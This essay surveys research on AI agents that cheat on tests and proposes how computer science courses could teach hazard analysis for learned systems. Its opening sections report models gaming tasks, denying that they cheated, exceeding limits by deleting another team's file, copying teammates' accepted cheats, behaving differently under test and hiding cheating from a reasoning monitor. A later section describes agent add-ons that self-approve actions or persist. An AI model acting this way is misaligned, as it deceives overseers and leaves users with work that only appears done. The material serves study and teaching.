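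In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much such behaviour can inflate a result. He gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions, and auditors checked each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when told not to.

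Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI examined on similar tasks cheated, and most would not admit it. People or other models can read the record of each run instead, but Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both make mistakes. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks, and a program detects when an agent takes one. This makes counts of cheating more dependable, although an agent might find a shortcut that nobody planted.

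### From 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models. For reward hacking, it gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating included both tampering with the score and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

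A gap that wide is not due to chance, and it shows that capable models do not inevitably cheat. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence because the measured rates are uncertain. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8.

A company choosing a model should still not read 0.8 per cent as the share of its own tasks that will go wrong. A scenario can detect cheating only if it contains an opportunity to cheat, and nobody knows how common such opportunities are in the company's work. A model that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent, but a company whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating in a fifth of its tasks. The score also cannot distinguish a model that seldom cheats from one that cheats more often when it does not suspect a test. Gray Swan sells private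 evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

Evidence from actual use is much rougher. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they cannot be used to calculate how often reward hacking happens because nobody knows how many tasks went well. They are mainly useful for finding situations that a test should include.

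### Agents that cheat in company

Both kinds of figure come mostly from agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on what happens in teams. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the problem.

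In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing its teammates' earlier work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34 per cent) still cheated.

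Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent of the time. Agents with no earlier work to look at also cheated, 30 of 68 when the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted and 4 of 68 when the instructions left this out.

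A system can behave differently under test even if it does not recognise the test. The 7 per cent measured for an agent working alone was correct, but it did not predict what the same model would do in a team. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of several agents as if they were independent would repeat the infusion pump mistake. People behave similarly, which is one reason courses on safety culture cover how a skipped check becomes normal once a manager has let it pass.

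The experiments do not measure how often this happens in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

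### Has engineering seen this before?

Machines without AI can also pass a test and then behave differently in use. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. Such tests take place on rollers and follow a fixed pattern, so the software could recognize them from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the speed over time. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

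Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A more careful laboratory test would have missed it. The EU later added road tests to its approval process. AI developers can similarly compare samples of real work, collected with users' permission, with the behavior predicted from tests.

The comparison is weaker on causes. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code, the people who ordered it and their emails, and courts could punish those responsible. A language model can behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to do so. It may recognise a test through the same general ability that lets it recognise a joke or a legal contract, and its developers may be as surprised as the regulator. In that case, punishing deceit would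 not help much, because the developers did not deceive anyone.

The behaviour is also harder to remove, because a model's developer can't delete an instruction and check that it is gone, as Volkswagen could. Training against the visible signs can hide the behaviour without removing it. Vaid describes earlier research in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning. When this training was strong, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

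Human operators are the closer precedent in one respect, because nobody designs them to behave well for an inspector. Hospital staff tend to clean their hands more often when an auditor is watching, and a pilot will probably follow the checklist more carefully on a check flight. Airlines therefore also analyse recorded data from routine flights, and some send observers who promise not to report individual crews. Unlike a careless pilot, who affects one aircraft at a time, a model that behaves differently under test may be running in thousands of products at once.

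Emissions are also easier to check than AI behavior. Anyone with the right equipment can measure nitrogen oxides at the exhaust, whatever the software does. Checking whether a chatbot's medical advice was sound requires knowing the right answer and what happened to the patient.

### What security students learn that hazard analysts do not

The hazard analysis methods assume that most causes of failure do not adapt to the analyst. A valve does not stick more often because the inspector has left, and a nurse who misreads a label is not trying to get around it. Security courses assume an adversary who studies the defences and attacks the weakest one, so students learn to be suspicious of good test results. If a team spends a week trying to break into a system and fails, they conclude only that this team found no way in during that week, not that none exists.

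They also learn not to accept what a component reports about itself, as the pharmacy's reviewer did with the duplicate orders, and to give each component only the access it needs, which limits the damage even if every test was misleading. AISI no longer connects models to the internet by default in its security exercises, a precaution that works whether or not the model correctly identifies its situation.

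Most of the failures described here can happen without a hostile plan, and a student who expects one may overlook a badly written task or a faulty test. Suspicion of such a plan is best treated as a working assumption, like the medical software rule that sets the probability of a software failure at 1, and it does not replace hazard analysis.

### Stating what a passed test establishes

After a test, a student should be able to write down exactly what it established. For the pharmacy's agent, the statement might be: "Version 4 of the agent, working alone on a practice database, damaged the data in one of 1,000 tasks copied from last month's requests, according to an automatic comparison of the data before and after." This is narrower than "the agent is 99.9 per cent safe", and each part of it suggests evidence that would undermine a prediction about use:

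| Part of the statement | Evidence that would undermine the prediction |
|---|---|
| Version 4 | The supplier has since replaced the underlying model |
| Working alone | Agents damage more data once they can read one another's work |
| On a practice database | The agent's reasoning identifies the database as a practice copy, and errors rise when the copy looks live |
| Last month's requests | Developers have begun to give the agent new kinds of task |
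| An automatic comparison | Someone reads 50 successful runs and finds tasks that the agent only appeared to finish |

A team should fill in the right-hand column before it runs the test, while nobody yet has a good result to defend.

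## How could a computer science course teach the failures of learned systems?

Some computing lecturers already teach safety in courses mainly about other subjects. Cleland-Huang and Rahimi, for example, reported in 2017 on adding safety work to graduate students' software projects. Other lecturers have based their safety teaching on small devices, a safety standard and, most recently, AI agents.

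### Testing devices that can do damage

*A safety-aware, systems-based approach to teaching software testing* (Silvis-Cividjian, 2018) describes a course for computer science graduates at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Silvis-Cividjian thought testing courses often misled students. They treated software apart from the people and machines around it, so students came to think testing meant checking small pieces of code against a list of functions. They also used small programs that somebody else had prepared, so students saw only part of the job.

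Her students learn the basics by working as both developer and tester. In a second module, industry experts in risk and testing advise them as they build and test safety-critical systems that run on microcontrollers, the small computers inside machines. Students have rated the course highly for years, but the ratings don't measure whether these students overlook fewer dangerous faults than others.

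A follow-up tutorial, *House of the Rising Flames*, comes closer to measuring skill. Students get miniature devices, such as a smart home, learn how the devices work and fail, and then hunt for bugs in a game. Since the lecturers supply the bugs, they can count the ones a student misses. The first run had 96 master's students in computer science. The lecturers reported frequent "Eureka!" moments and thought these justified some damaged hardware and a substantial amount of money and effort. The count of missed bugs would be more useful than these reports to another lecturer deciding whether to pay for the devices.

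Queen's University's *Safety Critical Software Engineering* also has students develop software for a safety-critical system, starting from its requirements, and includes hazard analysis. Its prerequisites are courses in electrical or mechatronics engineering, so many computer science students could not take it.

### Making the exam match the aim

Gallina's *An Education-oriented ISO 26262 Interpretation Combined with Constructive Alignment* starts from what graduates would have to do at work. In constructive alignment, an approach she took from the education researchers Biggs and Tang, a course's outcomes, activities and assessment all require the same action from students. The lecturer first writes each outcome as a verb with an object, such as "find hazards in an unfamiliar system". Students then practise finding hazards in class, and in the exam they have to find the hazards in an unfamiliar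 system. If the exam instead tested the definition of a hazard, the course would be misaligned, because students would sensibly learn definitions.

Gallina borrowed from the car safety standard ISO 26262 to choose the outcomes. Engineers who use the standard ask what happens if a component fails, and rate the resulting hazards from A to D, with D the most serious. Gallina treated the future employee as the component. She drew four outcomes from reading the standards and interviewing people in industry: compare safety standards, create a development plan based on risk, apply selected steps of a process, and write the documents that show conformance. She then asked what would happen if an employee did not understand why a structured process matters, or wrote documents that did not meet the requirements. Her answers led her to add skills such as modelling processes and working in teams. The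 group project required nearly the same things as the four outcomes.

Gallina's module took 40 hours and was meant for engineers at companies such as Volvo Trucks and Saab. It first ran in spring 2015, and she left its evaluation for later, so the paper describes a design method but reports no results from students. She gave every skill the highest rating and left any lowering to later talks with industry, so the ratings don't help a lecturer who is short of time decide which outcome to drop. The outcomes also concern process and paperwork, and a student could achieve all of them without finding a hazard that somebody else had missed.

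The "what if" questions are worth keeping, though. For learned systems, a lecturer might ask what happens if a graduate trains a model before anyone has decided which errors are dangerous, or trusts a good test result without asking how the test differed from use. Each question leads to something students should practise.

### Deciding whether to trust an agent's add-on

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes the trial closest to this subject, held in spring 2026 at the University of Washington Tacoma. In two cybersecurity courses, 22 students reviewed "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. A skill contains plain-English instructions, some settings and often a small program. Once installed, it stays in effect until somebody removes it.

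The students reviewed three useful skills. One saved reminders about assignments by adding text to its own instructions, which could change what the agent did in later sessions. Another spared the user repeated requests for permission by treating related actions as already approved. The third kept running after the user had stopped work. The programs in all three were harmless, so a student who checked only the code would find nothing wrong. In class, Wen and colleagues saw that students who found no fault in the code tended to conclude that the skill was safe. This is the same mistake as in the Mars Polar Lander case, in an example small enough for a lesson.

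Students wrote down whether they would approve the skill, require changes or reject it before they ran an automatic scanner and revised their answer. The activity took two sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Eleven students answered surveys before and after it, and their average confidence in applying the review procedure rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5. Wen and colleagues have good reason to treat this as a gain in confidence and not in learning. Before the activity, students were most confident about deciding what should happen before a skill is installed, but they then got that decision wrong when they looked only at the code.

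The students' worksheets would have been better evidence, because they held both the first and the revised recommendation, but the researchers did not collect them as data. Each skill also had exactly one fault, which the scanner always found, so students could learn to expect this every time. Adding a skill with no faults and another with a fault the scanner misses would prevent that, and would give four students the harder or more varied examples they asked for.

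### A proposed course

The course proposed below combines parts of the courses and experiments above with the methods that safety engineers teach. Nobody has tested it. It meets twice a week for 12 weeks. Students need to have taken one machine learning course and to know basic probability, but they need no engineering background.

All the work except one case concerns a single system, an invented clinic that receives 400 messages a day from patients. A learned model sorts them into an urgent queue, which a nurse reads within the hour, and a routine queue, which staff read within three days. The system suits a class because text is easy to obtain, a laptop can train the model, and everyone can imagine how a wrongly sorted message could kill someone. The messages are invented, so no patient's privacy is at risk. Leveson's students at MIT also stay with one case. They choose an accident and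 analyse a little more of it each week, first the hazard and the broken safety constraints, then who controlled what, then what those people wrongly believed, and finally which design changes might have prevented it.

| Week | Topic | Students' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A past accident, losses and hazards | Take a first test on an unseen system, then list who could get hurt at the clinic |
| 2 | Control structures | Draw who and what handles a message |
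| 3 | Unsafe control actions | Go through the four types for each command |
| 4 | Loss scenarios and shared causes | Hand in the hazard analysis |
| 5 | Requirements, data and labels | Train the first model |
| 6 | Distribution shift and learned bias | Predict a failure from the hazard analysis |
| 7 | What a given number of tests can show | Hand in the experiment |
| 8 | A case released in stages | Decide whether to launch a product |
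| 9 | Agents | Replace the sorting model with an agent and revise the analysis |
| 10 | Reward hacking and evaluation awareness | Look for shortcuts in the agent's tests |
| 11 | Safety cases | Hand in a two-page safety case |
| 12 | Attack and defence | Challenge another team's case, then take a second test on an unseen system |

The hazard analysis comes before any training because it changes what students train for. Suppose 20 of the day's 400 messages are urgent, and a team can choose between two models:

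| | Urgent messages caught | Routine messages marked urgent | Accuracy | Length of urgent queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 of 20 | 4 of 380 | 97% | 16 |
| Model B | 19 of 20 | 39 of 380 | 90% | 58 |

A team that starts with the model will probably pick A for its accuracy. If it has already written "the software puts a message in the routine queue when the patient describes chest pain", it will see that A does this eight times a day and will prefer B, as long as the nurse can read 58 messages on time and doesn't start skimming them because most are false alarms. The analysis should also turn up dangers that no model could remove, such as an urgent message that arrives on Friday evening when nobody is reading either queue.

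For the experiment, each team takes one scenario from its analysis and predicts how the model will fail. A team might suspect that the model misses patients who play down their symptoms. To test this, it writes 50 pairs of messages, such as "I have crushing chest pain" and "bit of a tight chest, probably nothing". If the model catches 46 of the direct messages and 31 of the understated ones, the team has found a failure. It then has to find a remedy and check whether that causes new errors elsewhere. Harvard's students reproduce published failures, which is easier to set and mark, but here students have to find their own. The lecturer should mark the prediction and the design of the test, not whether the model failed, or teams will look for trivial failures.

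In week 8, students decide whether to go ahead with a launch, using only the information the real company had at the time, as in the IChemE Safety Centre's videos. Before the last stage, they write one page giving their decision and the evidence they would have asked for. The case needs a reliable record. MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) warns students in Leveson's graduate course that press reports from before an official investigation are "almost always completely wrong", and most AI incidents have never had one.

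The safety case is short so that another team can attack all of it in a week. One team might claim that no urgent message waits more than an hour while the clinic is open. The attackers could point out that the team measured the hour from when the message entered the queue, though the software loads new messages only every 30 minutes. To discourage bluffing, a team loses marks for weaknesses that the attackers find, but not for those it disclosed itself. Attackers earn marks only for objections that the lecturer accepts.

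A reasonable split would be 20 per cent for the hazard analysis, 20 for the experiment, 20 for the safety case and the attack combined, 10 for the staged case, and 30 for the final test on an unseen system. The test has the largest share because the other assignments are mostly teamwork on a system that students have discussed for weeks, and only the test shows whether a student can do the same work alone on a new system.

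### Two weeks in a machine learning course

Many departments will not have room for a new course, but they could use two weeks of an existing machine learning course. Four 80-minute meetings would provide 320 minutes. The Stuttgart students had about 300 minutes of lecture, training and analysis for their first method, so two weeks is enough time for one method but not three.

STPA is the better choice because the Stuttgart students found the most requirements with it, and it makes students look beyond the model. But the Stuttgart students found fault tree notation easier, and Eunsuk Kang has used fault trees in a Carnegie Mellon lecture on mistakes by machine learning components. In that lecture, students evaluate the risk of a mistake and then design ways to reduce it. A lecturer with only one class session should probably copy it.

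With two weeks, the module could use a model that the class has already trained:

- Meeting 1: students spend 15 minutes listing, alone and without a method, how a product built on their model could hurt someone. They then learn about losses and hazards and draw the control structure.
- Meeting 2: they go through the four types of unsafe control action and write two loss scenarios, one of which must not involve a mistake by the model.
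- Meeting 3: they analyse a second product in pairs, with the lecturer going round the room.
- Meeting 4: they test one predicted failure on their own model and write down exactly what the test established.

For homework, each student analyses a third product. The assignment needs to count for perhaps a tenth of the course grade, because students skip ungraded material first. In the chemical engineering survey, the departments that taught safety only within other courses expected the least of their students. The module leaves out accidents, safety cases and evaluation awareness, and students should not finish it thinking they can analyse an agent.

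### Grading students on a system they have not seen

Suppose the unseen system is an app that classifies mushrooms in photographs as safe or unsafe to eat. Before the test, three people who know about safety, machine learning or mushrooms each list ways someone could be harmed. They merge the lists and agree on 20 scenarios in five groups. Students then have 90 minutes and must give the cause, the dangerous state and the loss for each scenario.

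Two graders match the students' scenarios to the list without knowing whose they are. The scores use the same names as in the Stuttgart experiment, but the denominator is now the experts' list and not whatever the students found between them:

Recall = listed scenarios the student found ÷ all listed scenarios

Coverage = groups in which the student found at least one ÷ all groups

Here are two invented students:

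| Group | Listed | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model confuses two species | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Conditions differ from the training data | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Users misread or ignore the answer | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| The company updates or sells the app badly | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything works, but the parts combine badly | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 7 |

Student A has a recall of 45 per cent (9/20) and a coverage of 60 per cent (3/5). Student B has a recall of 35 per cent and a coverage of 100 per cent. A thinks like someone who has taken a good machine learning course. B found fewer scenarios but would have asked what happens when the app shows "probably edible" and the user ignores "probably". If recall and coverage count equally, B scores 67.5 and A scores 52.5. If recall counts for four-fifths, both score 48. Students should know the weights beforehand.

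Graders also need to record the share of a student's scenarios that make sense, to stop students from writing down everything they can think of. If A wrote 14, of which nine matched the list, two were sound but new and three were too vague to use, that share is 11/14, or 79 per cent. Graders then need to add the two new scenarios to the list for everyone. With 22 scenarios on the list, A's recall rises to 50 per cent and B's falls to 32 per cent.

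Matching takes judgement, but people can learn to agree on it. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for language models built from 3,000 hazard analyses by carmakers' safety engineers. Two engineers reviewed every case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. If 40 students each wrote 14 scenarios and two graders each spent 30 seconds on every scenario, the grading would take a little over nine hours in total.

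In a bigger class, a language model could do a first pass of the grading. When Wu and colleagues had one score 180 answers against the engineers' references, its rankings correlated with those of certified engineers between 0.81 and 0.95, depending on what it was judging. Those answers came from language models and concerned one kind of car fault, so a lecturer would still have to check a sample of students' work by hand.

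The SAFARI results also show why students should have to write out the whole chain. Several of the nine models scored almost perfectly on naming the people at risk, but the best score for linking the fault to the hazardous event in the right circumstances was 0.20 out of 1. A grading scheme that rewarded "a pedestrian could get hurt" would have given those several models top marks.

The lecturer compares results from the week 1 and week 12 tests to find out whether the course works. Half the class gets the mushroom app first and another product last, and the other half gets them in the opposite order, so that an easier product in week 12 isn't mistaken for progress. Students may still improve just because they have taken such a test before. A second class that takes both tests but not the course would show whether this is the case. The week 1 score should not count towards anyone's grade,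 or students will do badly on purpose.

### What an expert list leaves out

The list's weakness is that it makes the experts' knowledge the upper limit. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that safety analysis cannot have an answer key as programming exercises do. Five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for one system, and nobody can verify that a list is complete before a product is in use. The same event can also be trivial in one place and deadly in another. In his example, an unexpected movement of a robot's arm matters little in a supervised factory but a great deal in the home of someone with dementia.

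For learned systems, the list also becomes outdated. Experts who wrote one in 2020 would probably not have included agents that start to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A student who suggested this failure then might have got no marks, or lost some for being vague. The rule about new scenarios helps only if the graders recognise a good idea that they had not thought of.

An alternative is to rate each item on its merits, without a list. *Farsight* (2024), which introduces a tool that shows developers possible harms while they write prompts, took this approach. In 42 sessions, people imagined how AI applications could do harm, and seven raters then judged all 989 suggestions. This method gives credit for originality, but it cannot show what people missed. The raters were researchers in responsible AI, not specialists in the applications or people the applications might affect.

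A lecturer can use later incidents as a partial remedy. Students list the ways a product already on the market could fail, and the lecturer keeps their lists. A year later, if the product has caused an incident, the lecturer checks whether the lists include something like it. No expert could have biased this answer key, since it did not exist when the students wrote. The method is too slow and patchy for grading, but over several years it would show a department how well its students anticipate real failures, which an exam cannot show.

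### The system or the model?

Teaching control structures leaves less time for experiments with models, but students seem receptive to the wider view. *Beyond Models* (2026) describes a project course on building AI-enabled systems in which students named data, evaluation and the design of the whole system as their main lessons. One wrote that "machine learning is not about constructing models; it's about data". The course was designed to teach this, so the students' remarks at the end show that they absorbed the lesson, but not that they build safer systems.

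The argument for teaching about the whole system is that a good model can still be part of a deadly product, as with the clinic's Friday evenings. Others argue for teaching about the model itself, because students who have never made one fail tend to treat its failures as random, like those of a worn valve. They then add a second model as a backup without checking whether both learned from the same messages. Students who have never seen a model find a shortcut also cannot judge how far to trust a passed test.

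The proposed course gives priority to the system and uses hazard analysis to choose the experiments. This suits most students, who will build products on models that other people trained. A course for people who expect to train general models should give priority to the model instead, since they will know a lot about the training and little about the products. Carnegie Mellon's goals for a safety lecture cover both the model and the system. Students should understand why a model's robustness matters for safety, and should be able to apply hazard analysis and understand its limitations.

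### Present harms or more capable systems?

Lecturers also disagree about whether to spend class time on harms that AI systems already cause or on those that more capable ones might cause. In a class on biased hiring software, students can study real cases and test their ideas on a model available to them. An AI system that resists being shut down could cause a much worse loss, but students may have nothing to test and can end up only exchanging opinions.

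A course can use STPA to teach the failures of both simple models and capable agents. Mylius analysed a capable AI agent with the same STPA steps that an engineer would use for a pump. In week 9 of the proposed course, the clinic replaces the sorting model with an agent that can also read medical records and book appointments. The earlier unsafe control actions are still possible, and the agent adds new ones. It might close messages without answering them because the clinic measures how many are still open. It might also handle messages more carefully when they look like a test.

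Students should label each scenario by the evidence for it: observed in use, produced in an experiment, or not yet observed. Scenarios with the third label should still be kept, but the choice of safeguard depends on the evidence. The clinic can measure how many messages are wrongly closed and use the results to reduce that number. For a failure nobody has observed, the clinic has to limit what the agent can do, for instance by giving it no way to delete a record.

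About three of the 12 weeks seems a fair share to spend on agents and misleading tests if students have just learned the method. This is a judgement, because no experiment compares the two kinds of content.

### Should students use a language model before they can do it alone?

Students will have language models at work, and Mylius points out that a method with clearly defined steps makes it easier to hand some steps to a model. A course that banned models would therefore train students for a job that is disappearing. But someone has to judge what the model produces. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. Tetteh and colleagues found that models from different companies also vary widely in thoroughness, and a student who sees only one model's list cannot tell how much it leaves out.

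The models that Wu and colleagues tested were weakest at rating risks. The best scored 0.26 out of 1 at assigning ISO 26262's safety levels, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. Asking the models to reason step by step often made their ratings worse. Among cases that needed a safety level, the share that the models rated as needing none rose from 15 to 41 per cent. Yet a beginner would have found the longer reasoning more convincing. The models included GPT-5.5, and newer ones may do better.

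Experiments disagree about whether using AI stops people from learning. In a trial with about a thousand secondary school students, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to GPT-4 raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam taken without it by 17 per cent. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood it less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the study had 52 participants, and that those who used AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz while the others averaged 67 per cent. Techzine calls the first score 17 per cent lower, but the difference is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the higher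 score.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for solving fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of those three problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent. This experiment probably exaggerated the gap, because the researchers excluded people who could not do basic fractions but missed some who had the AI's help. In a second experiment, which tested everyone beforehand, the figures were 71 and 77 per cent. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent.

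In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 4 points higher a week later. Most of them had used it to explain things. The few who had it do the work seemed to lose their advantage, but they were only about seven people, or 9 per cent of those who used AI, so that result could easily be chance.

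The results are consistent if AI's effect on learning depends on what it replaces. An explanation of gene editing replaces a search for a web page, and the student still has to understand it, whereas a solved fraction problem replaces the exercise itself. A finished list of hazards is much more like the solved problem, because the skill is in thinking of hazards that have not been listed yet. None of these experiments involved hazard analysis, so this is an argument by analogy.

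Siddique theorises that engineers who see a model's list of hazards before making their own will search within the model's categories, spend most of their time checking its findings, doubt any hazard it did not mention, and be given less time because the first draft was so quick. Suppose an engineer alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and a model alone finds 65 per cent. In his example, the two together find 68 per cent if the model goes first, which is worse than the engineer alone, and 90 per cent if the engineer goes first and the model then adds to the list.

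Siddique says that these figures are illustrative and that nobody has measured them. The comparison is also uneven, because his calculation cuts the engineer's time by 40 per cent when the model goes first but not when the engineer does. With the same cut in both cases, the engineer who goes first starts from 0.6 × 85, or 51 per cent, and the model's additions bring the total to only about 67 per cent. On his assumptions, then, working first helps only if someone protects the time for it, which a lecturer can do but a company under pressure may not.

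In the proposed course, students therefore do the first four weeks' analysis without a language model, and do the central part in class on paper because nobody can enforce this rule on homework. After handing in their work, they ask a model to analyse the clinic, compare the two analyses, and write half a page on what each missed and which of the model's hazards they reject. From week 5 they may use models freely, as long as they mark where each idea came from. The final test gives them an hour alone and then half an hour with a model, with separate scores for each part. A student who finds 45 per cent alone and 70 per cent with help has learned to use the tool, while one who goes from 10 to 65 per cent has mostly learned to copy from it and would have no way of noticing the remaining 35 per cent.
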